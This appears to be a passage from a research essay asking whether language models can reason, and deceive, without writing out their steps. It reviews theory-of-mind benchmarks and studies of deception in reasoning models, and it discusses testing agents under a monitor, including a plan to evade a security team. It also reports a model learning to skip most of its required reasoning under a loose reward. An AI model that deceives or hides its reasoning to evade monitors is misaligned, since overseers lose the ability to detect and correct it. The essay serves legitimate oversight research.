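Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 3,200 questions. They then tested the models on stories with four levels of nested belief, one more than in the training stories of the same type. The seven-billion-parameter model got 94.0% right when trained only on final answers, and 82.8% when trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. GPT-4o got 46.2% with written reasoning and no special training.

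This may not show that models can keep track of several people's beliefs without writing anything out, because a model with only half a billion parameters rose from 23.8% to 88.2% by the same method, and a network that small probably learned a pattern in the program that generates the stories. Lu and colleagues likewise conclude that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without simulating anybody's mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem with older tests. GPT-4 does as well as people on false-belief questions that were probably in its training data, but models don't always answer reworded versions correctly.

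A side result from Lu and colleagues bears on whether models will keep writing out reasoning they don't need. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the reward required a reasoning section but didn't require it to be useful. The model learned to leave out most of its reasoning. Its replies became 88.4% shorter, while its accuracy on another set of belief questions rose from 40.7% to 79.2%.

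Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and found no consistent advantage for reasoning. On HiToM, which has up to four levels of belief and includes characters who deceive, DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.4% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 54.9%. The non-reasoning models could write up to 2,048 tokens, so the comparison doesn't test reasoning without written steps. The same limit may have lowered the reasoning models' scores by cutting off some replies, since DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens. Instructions to reason step by step raised the non-reasoning models' scores on HiToM, in one case from 52.5% to 64.7%, which suggests that writing out steps helps with deeply nested beliefs.

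Whether strategic thinking needs written steps may depend on what kind of task it resembles. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* analyzes more than 100 papers and runs new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and finds that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, models did almost as well when they answered at once, except where the question or the reply contained an equals sign. If deciding to deceive is like answering an ordinary question about people, a model may lose little by not writing. If it is more like a long calculation, the tests are stronger evidence that it needs written steps. The deception in the example looks like answering an ordinary question, while a plan to evade a whole security team over several weeks looks more like a long calculation.

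None of these tests requires a model to deceive anyone without writing out its reasoning. Research on deception in reasoning models can't always show whether models can do this, because some of it identifies deception by the written reasoning. For instance, *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) describes strategic deception as a deliberate departure from the truth, which the model's intermediate steps justify as a way to reach a goal. A model that deceived without writing such steps would not fit this description.

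### Testing the whole task

Besides testing whole agents under a monitor, Balesni and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent can complete harmful tasks without any written reasoning. This is a more direct test of what hop counts are meant to measure. Evaluators also don't have to decide how many hops a deception contains, because the task determines which facts are in the prompt, how many passes the model gets and how often it has to change its plan.

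Testing agents on whole tasks brings back some of the problems that led researchers to choose simple questions. If an agent fails, the tester doesn't know whether the task needed more hidden reasoning than the agent could do, the agent lacked an ordinary skill, or it declined to try. Allowing written reasoning on the same task would help to separate these explanations, because an agent that succeeds only when it can write has the skills and is willing to try. If the agent succeeds without writing, it may have used a routine memorised in training. Success on variations of the task where such a routine would fail would make that less likely.
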